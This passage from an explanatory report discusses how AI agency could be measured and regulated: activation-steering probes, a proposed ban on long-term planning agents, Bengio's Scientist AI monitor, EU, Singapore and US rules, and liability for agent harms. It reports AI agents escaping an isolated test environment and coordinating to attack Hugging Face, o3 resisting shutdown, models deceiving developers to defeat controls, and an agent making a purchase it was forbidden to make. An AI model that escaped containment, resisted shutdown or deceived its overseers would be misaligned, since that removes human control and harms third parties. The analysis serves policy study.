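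- Preference rigidity is how far a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, regardless of what each task requires. A rigid coding agent might insist on one style of solution everywhere.
- Independent operation is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking for clarification.
- Goal persistence is how far it keeps pursuing a goal when its first attempts fail.

Independent operation is close to operational independence. High preference rigidity could be a sign of goal independence, since it involves preferences that don't come from the task, but a developer might have deliberately trained the system to have those preferences. None of the three is a measure of self-governance.

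The technique comes from an experimental chatbot dashboard, which displays what the model has inferred about a user's age, gender, education and social position, and lets the user change it. Boddy and Joseph would train similar probes on tasks in which an agent shows more or less of each dimension. One probe would read the current level. Another would supply a direction, *v*, which software would add to the model's internal activity, *h*, as it worked:

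$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the size and sign of the change. Suppose the scale runs from −1 to 1, the first probe measures an agent's persistence at 0.8, and the operator wants 0.3. The software would adjust α until the measurement fell to 0.3. An agent in a power station might have high persistence but low rigidity and low independence, so that it would do its job reliably but defer to people. A research assistant could have more independence.

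Boddy and Joseph suggest two kinds of rule besides sector limits and insurance prices based on these readings. Regulators could require tests before release, like crash tests for cars, to check that an agent stays within its limits when someone tries to push it beyond them. They could also set a ceiling that no developer may exceed in any sector, similar to emissions limits.

Boddy and Joseph proposed this method in 2025 without testing it, and they say it needs validation on different agents and in different fields. The dashboard is encouraging, but it changes what a model infers about a user, which may be much simpler than how the model pursues a goal. Adjusting an agent's internal activity until a probe gives the right reading might also leave the agent's conduct much as it was. A certifier would have to check the readings against behaviour, and would then face the usual problems of testing.

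### Forbidding what nobody can test

If no certificate is good enough for some agents, governments could ban them. Cohen and colleagues propose banning sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", roughly, systems designed to prefer one plan to another because it better serves a given goal over a long period. They are most concerned about reinforcement learning, because a sufficiently capable agent that tries to maximize its long-term reward has a reason to take control of whatever supplies the reward and to stop people from interfering.

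Cohen and colleagues argue that testing can't show that such an agent is safe, because a test is likely to be either dangerous or uninformative. If the agent has a real opportunity to escape human control, the test could be a disaster. If it has no such opportunity and can recognise this, its good behaviour is little evidence that it is safe. The Mythos 5 incident was a mild version of this dilemma. Cohen and colleagues would also require reports on the resources needed to build these agents, such as large amounts of computation.

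The proposal has the advantage of not requiring anyone to detect a hidden goal. But companies now routinely use reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks, and nobody can say exactly which of these agents would be "sufficiently capable". The amount of computation is a poor proxy for capability, as Osogami and Pasfield both point out, and better methods can produce the same ability with less of it. A ban would also need international enforcement, or development might move to other countries.

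A more basic objection is that real models may not behave like ideal reward-seekers. OpenAI's o3 stopped resisting shutdown in Google DeepMind's tests when it was clear which instruction took priority. Cohen and colleagues could fairly reply that o3 was far less capable than the systems they have in mind. But the case for the ban then rests on theory about systems that don't exist yet, while the ban would burden useful products.

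### A scientist without goals

Bengio and colleagues would rather build powerful AI that isn't an agent. Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that develops theories to explain the available evidence and another that uses those theories to answer questions. It would estimate what is true without trying to please anyone or bring about any outcome. If its data included a web page saying that the earth is flat, it should learn only that someone made that claim.

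The system would also keep several theories in play and weight its answers by how probable each theory is:

$$P(\text{harm})=\sum_i P(\text{theory}_i)\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory}_i)$$

The Scientist AI would be useful for checking other systems' actions because it would weight the risk under each theory by how likely that theory is. Suppose an agent is about to delete some old files. On one theory, which is 70% likely, the files are duplicates and the risk of harm is 1%. On the other, which is 30% likely, they may be the only copies and the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%. With a limit of 1%, the Scientist AI would block the deletion, even though the risk is only 1% on the more likely theory.

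One objection is that users could easily turn the system into an agent. A user could ask which action would most probably achieve a goal, have software carry out the answer, and repeat. The system would still have no goals of its own, but the software would give it operational independence. Regulators would still have to control how people used the system.

Companies have strong commercial reasons to sell agents. Boddy and Joseph expect development of agents to continue despite the risks, so they want to limit agency instead of removing it. Bengio and colleagues could reply that a Scientist AI could supervise those agents. But if the supervisor slows an agent down or often blocks harmless actions, operators will be tempted to raise the level of risk it allows.

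The supervisor would also need certification. Inspectors could compare its estimates with what happened. If it gives each of a group of actions a 1% chance of causing harm, about one in a hundred should do so. This check is practical for harms that happen often enough to count, such as deleted files and wrong refunds, but not for catastrophes. Someone would also have to define "harm" precisely enough for the supervisor to estimate its probability.

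## What do present laws and proposals require, and who answers for an agent's acts?

Major AI laws and proposals set duties according to what people use a system for, how much computing power its training took, or how large its developer is. None bases them on whether the system has goals of its own. When an agent causes harm, courts and regulators look for a responsible person or company.

### The European Union's AI Act

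The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy". An introductory note explains this as some independence from human involvement. Very little operational independence is enough, so a program that ranks job applications without anyone approving each score would qualify. The definition also allows for "explicit or implicit objectives", so it would presumably still cover a system that had picked up an unintended goal in training, but the goal wouldn't trigger any extra duty.

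Most duties under the Act depend on how a system is used. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring. Before a provider can sell a high-risk system, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which covers areas including risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and whether people can oversee and stop the system. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside inspection. A bank's refund agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, but an agent that decided who got a loan would be.

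Separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's "level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. This is the closest the Act comes to making agency a reason for stricter rules, though it again concerns operational independence.

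The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The argument for rules based on use is that a mistake in hiring matters more than a mistake in recommending films, whatever model made it. But a general agent can be put to new uses. A small firm that asks its AI office assistant to choose between job applicants gives the agent a high-risk purpose, and the firm could take on a provider's legal duties without realising it. Reed and colleagues' complaint that required procedures may not make anyone safer also applies, especially where companies assess themselves.

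### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) for organisations that use agents. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and data, giving each agent an identity so that people can trace its actions, and requiring human approval before actions that are costly or hard to reverse. It also warns that people who approve many actions may stop paying attention.

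These measures suit coding and shopping agents better than a computing power threshold does, because they apply to what an agent can access. The authority can also revise them quickly. However, the framework is voluntary, and a careful company would probably do most of this anyway. Nobody checks compliance, so a careless company can ignore the framework, although the company remains liable under ordinary law.

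### Licensed verifiers in the United States

The United States has no general federal AI law. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, and members of Congress want to add outside checks. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for public comment. In July they introduced a revised version of the draft's rules for advanced models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in committee.

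The June draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and would require outside verification for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The July bill has three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the one below.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
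| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and have an outside audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The licensed verifiers, called independent verification organisations, assess whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, while the annual audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, at first for up to 45 days.

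Hadfield, who helped develop the idea, defends it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She argues that present transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework", and that the tests needed to judge these models don't exist yet. Licensing private verifiers, she says, would create a market for inventing those tests. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes a voluntary version for states, in which companies that pass would earn a seal of approval and perhaps some protection from lawsuits.

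Developers would choose and pay their verifiers, an arrangement that could reward leniency. Both texts include rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, explains that under the June draft nobody could sue a verifier for losses caused by a model it had audited. That protection may be needed to attract verifiers to such risky work, but it removes a good reason for them to be careful.

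The standard is also questionable because it makes safeguards acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, although few people would choose to run that risk for someone else's profit.

Others object to the bills' scope. McGuireWoods (2026), a law firm, notes that most companies that only use AI would have no duties under the June draft. The draft would therefore do little about an email agent that loses an instruction. It would also override state laws on model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little, while Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill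 to regulate AI* (2026) describes the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

### An industry-funded regulator

Another proposal would create an AI regulator modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by American brokerage firms. FINRA inspects and disciplines these firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop such a plan. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, had just proposed a similar body, an industry-funded board of technical experts that would review advanced models under federal oversight.

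The proposal is appealing because experts could update tests quickly and treat companies consistently. In June, export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and developers complained that the government was improvising. A model's capability would probably determine whether the proposal applied to it, but it was still unclear which tests the Treasury's version would require.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that a private body that could keep a model off the market would hold something close to government power, so the Constitution would require officials to supervise it closely. The more closely they supervised it, the slower it would become, and speed was the main reason for making it private. Frazier would rather have several specialised private bodies do the testing, each supervised by an existing agency, and leave fines and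 bans to the government.

Scholars also disagree about who should oversee those who supervise AI. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, notes that after a Supreme Court decision in June, the President controls almost every federal agency, so he prefers an independent standards board with outside auditors, as in accounting. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, wants a government commission that could investigate, make rules and issue emergency orders, though he doubts that Congress can make it fully independent.

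Accounting is only a partial model for regulating AI. Auditors can compare a company's reported cash with its bank balance, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check a model for hidden goals. An industry-funded board would have to choose the tests while its funders had a strong interest in passing them.

### Rules before release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines stronger government powers that are not yet law. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess risks, accept outside tests and have evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

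An attack in July shows why rules that apply only at release may come too late. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, reports that agents OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate, and that about 700 carried out the attack. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the faulty isolation earlier.

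David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules for their own benefit. This is a reasonable worry, since Anthropic can afford requirements that would ruin a smaller rival, but the requirements could still reduce risk. It is harder to say what testers would learn from a 90-day waiting period, since the extra time may not help if the model recognises their tests.

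### Consumer agents and rogue agents

Despite its name, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act mainly concerns competition. He released a draft in June and introduced the bill on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that platforms with more than 50 million monthly American users would have to let people authorise agents to manage accounts and make transactions for them. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) adds that a federal registry would list trusted agents, which would have duties like those of a fiduciary, who is legally bound to act in a client's interest.

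According to Tech Policy Press, agents that work for users could help them find better deals and avoid manipulative websites. A duty of loyalty would also be useful if a shop secretly paid an agent's maker to have the agent recommend its products. But giving agents access to more accounts increases the damage they can do by mistake, and a loyal agent may still be incompetent. Buyers might also take a listing on the registry as proof of safety.

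Two other proposals deal directly with agents that get out of control. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a September House bill that calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents on government and company networks. Senator Josh Hawley has called for legislation that would make technology companies liable for their agents' attacks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The House bill could help contain an attack, but network owners would do much of the work. Hawley's proposal would give developers a stronger reason to prevent attacks, though lawsuits would come only after the harm.

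### The triggers compared

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who checks | Is independent agency a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but the main duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Use | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Generality, with more duties for computing power or designation | AI Office | No, but "autonomy" can count towards designation |
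| Singapore's framework | Voluntary guidance | Use of an agent | The organisation itself | No, only operational independence |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Computing power and revenue | Licensed verifiers | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Computing power, revenue and spending | Auditors and licensed verifiers | No |
| AI AGENT Act | Introduced in the Senate | Agents acting for consumers, and platform size | Federal Trade Commission | No, only operational independence |
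| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House | Dangerous agents on networks | To be settled by the standards | No, but a "rogue" agent might have it |
| FINRA-style regulator | Under discussion | Probably capability | Industry-funded experts under federal supervision | No |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Advanced models | Outside testers and government | No |

The FRONTIER Act treats a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report a model that deceived them to defeat their controls, if this happened outside a test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Goal independence could cause both kinds of behaviour, but so could a model going too far to finish an assigned task. The bill applies either way, so an inspector wouldn't have to determine the cause.

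### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines undermine the usual way of assigning blame:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and control it.
2. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee or control.
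3. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

He thought society could either give up these machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility couldn't close.

The second premise is plausible for AI agents, since developers can't predict everything a trained model will do, but the first is too strong. A company that knows its agent is unpredictable is responsible for releasing it, just as a zookeeper is responsible for opening a tiger's cage.

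The law can also hold a company strictly liable, which means it must pay for certain kinds of harm however careful it was. There may still be nobody to blame morally when a careful company's agent causes an accident, but the victim would at least receive compensation.

### Agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose judging an AI program's conduct by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and holding the people who design, deploy and use it responsible for meeting them. Many laws depend on what somebody intended, and present AI systems lack human-like intentions. If courts looked for an intention in the program and found none, companies could escape liability by having it do what an employee would be punished for.

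Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, reached a similar conclusion about consumer protection in September 2026. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, Ferguson thinks that existing law already makes companies answer for their agents, and that human-like language about agents can shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that we wouldn't ask what to do about a tool that had done what someone told it to. The comparison is weaker when an agent does something nobody told it to do, but his conclusion can still be right because the company decided what the agent could access.

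Hacking law fits agents less well. Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony by the law professor Paul Ohm that the main American hacking statute applies only when a person accesses a computer intentionally. If the people who ran a test never meant their agents to leave it, prosecutors might be unable to prove a crime. If Ayres and Balkin's approach were applied to hacking, liability would depend on whether the company took reasonable care to contain its agents.

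### An unauthorised purchase

Suppose Maria asks a travel company's AI agent to find a flight for under $400 and to check with her before buying. The agent runs on another company's model. It buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,900 with her saved card.

Most American states have adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no person reviews the transaction, so the sale to Maria, the user, isn't void merely because a program made it. The airline could argue that she gave the agent her card and appeared to authorise the purchase. She could reply that she had expressly forbidden it. Courts have decided few such cases, and the outcome may depend on the terms she accepted and on what the airline could see.

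She probably has a better claim against the travel company, which is the deployer. It promised an agent that would check with her, and it could have built a harness that blocked every payment until she pressed a button. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a comparable case against Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a customer wrong information about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay.

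The model's developer is further from the sale and may never have known that Maria existed. Its contract with the travel company may also limit what it owes. But it knows more than anyone else about the model's weaknesses. If its tests showed that the model often ignored instructions to wait for approval, and the developer hid this from customers, the travel company would have a good argument for recovering the money from the developer.

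The cause of the mistake therefore matters a great deal.

| What went wrong | Who should most plausibly bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Maria had raised the limit to $2,000, turned off approvals and forgotten | Maria |
| The travel company's harness lost her instruction | The travel company |
| The model ignored the instruction, as its developer knew it often did | The travel company at first, then perhaps the developer |
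| A fraudulent website misled the agent | The fraudster, or the travel company if its safeguards were poor |

Maria can't find out which of these happened unless someone kept good records. Ferguson said that "audit trails tell the real story". A useful trail would show her original instruction, what reached the model and which permissions the agent had. If no one had to keep such records, the companies could blame each other and leave her to pay the bill.

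Since January 2026, California has barred developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't careless or that someone else was at fault. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective software, even without proof that they were careless. But the rules cover only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't compensate Maria for an expensive ticket.

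### Should an AI agent be a legal person?

A legal person can hold its own rights and duties. For example, it can own property, make contracts and be sued. Companies are legal persons even though they aren't conscious, so an AI wouldn't have to be conscious to be one.

The practical case for personhood is that it could make compensation easier to get. If Maria's agent had its own insurance and assets, she could claim against it without working out whether the travel company or the developer was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, partly so that they could compensate people for any damage they caused. The Commission didn't adopt the idea. A separate, moral argument is that an AI system with interests would need rights to protect them, but this depends more on its moral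 status than on its ability to act.

The case against making an agent a legal person is stronger at present. An agent has only the money someone gives it, so a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with almost no assets. Victims could sue the agent, win and receive nothing. A fine might not deter the agent either, and it is unclear what punishing it would mean when its developer can run thousands of copies. Compulsory insurance for the companies involved could compensate Maria just as well without making the agent a legal person.

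Some American states have already ruled out personhood for AI, Idaho by a 2022 law and Utah by one in 2024. In October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. The Air Canada case supports his concern, because the airline tried to use its chatbot's supposed independence to obscure its own responsibility.

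These objections apply mainly to personhood as a way of assigning liability. They don't settle what people would owe to an AI system that could suffer. The Idaho and Utah legislatures could repeal their bans if good evidence of moral status appeared, though a ban might make it harder to get a court to consider that evidence.

### If an AI system did have its own goals

Most of these rules would still apply if AI systems were proven to have independent goals, because the conditions that trigger them would still be met, but some definitions might cause trouble. The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, a Senate bill, defined the AI systems covered by its certification rules as producing outputs for "human-defined objectives". A company could have argued that a system pursuing an unintended goal fell outside those rules. If that argument had succeeded,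 the system most in need of checking would have been exempt. It would probably have failed if the system also did assigned work, but the EU's wording avoids the problem.

Liability would change more. In many places, the owner of a dog that has never been aggressive may escape liability for its first bite, but an owner who knows the dog is dangerous must pay even if they were careful. A developer that learned its model had an unintended goal would be like the second owner. Proof of goal independence would worsen the company's legal position from then on, because it could no longer call the resulting harm unforeseeable. Harm that occurred before anyone knew about the goal would be harder to address under negligence rules, which is the best argument for strict liability.

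More responsibility would also move from deployers to developers. Suppose Maria's agent had bought the expensive ticket because training had left the model with a goal of spending as much as possible. The travel company could have limited the agent's payments but couldn't easily have discovered the goal. Regulators might want to suspend the model for every business that used it. The FRONTIER Act would allow this if the risk were imminent and catastrophic, but overspending on flights wouldn't meet that standard, so regulators would need an ordinary power to recall defective products.

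If AI systems had independent agency, Ayres and Balkin's description of them as lacking intentions might no longer be accurate. Their solution could still work, because courts can apply a standard of reasonable care whether or not the agent had intentions. The gap in the hacking statute would also remain, because the statute concerns a person's intentions and the agent wouldn't be a person.

Goal independence alone would be a poor reason to hold an AI system responsible for its acts, because a system can have its own goals without understanding its duties. The case for holding a self-governing system responsible would be stronger if it did understand them, but the company that released it would still have chosen what it could access.
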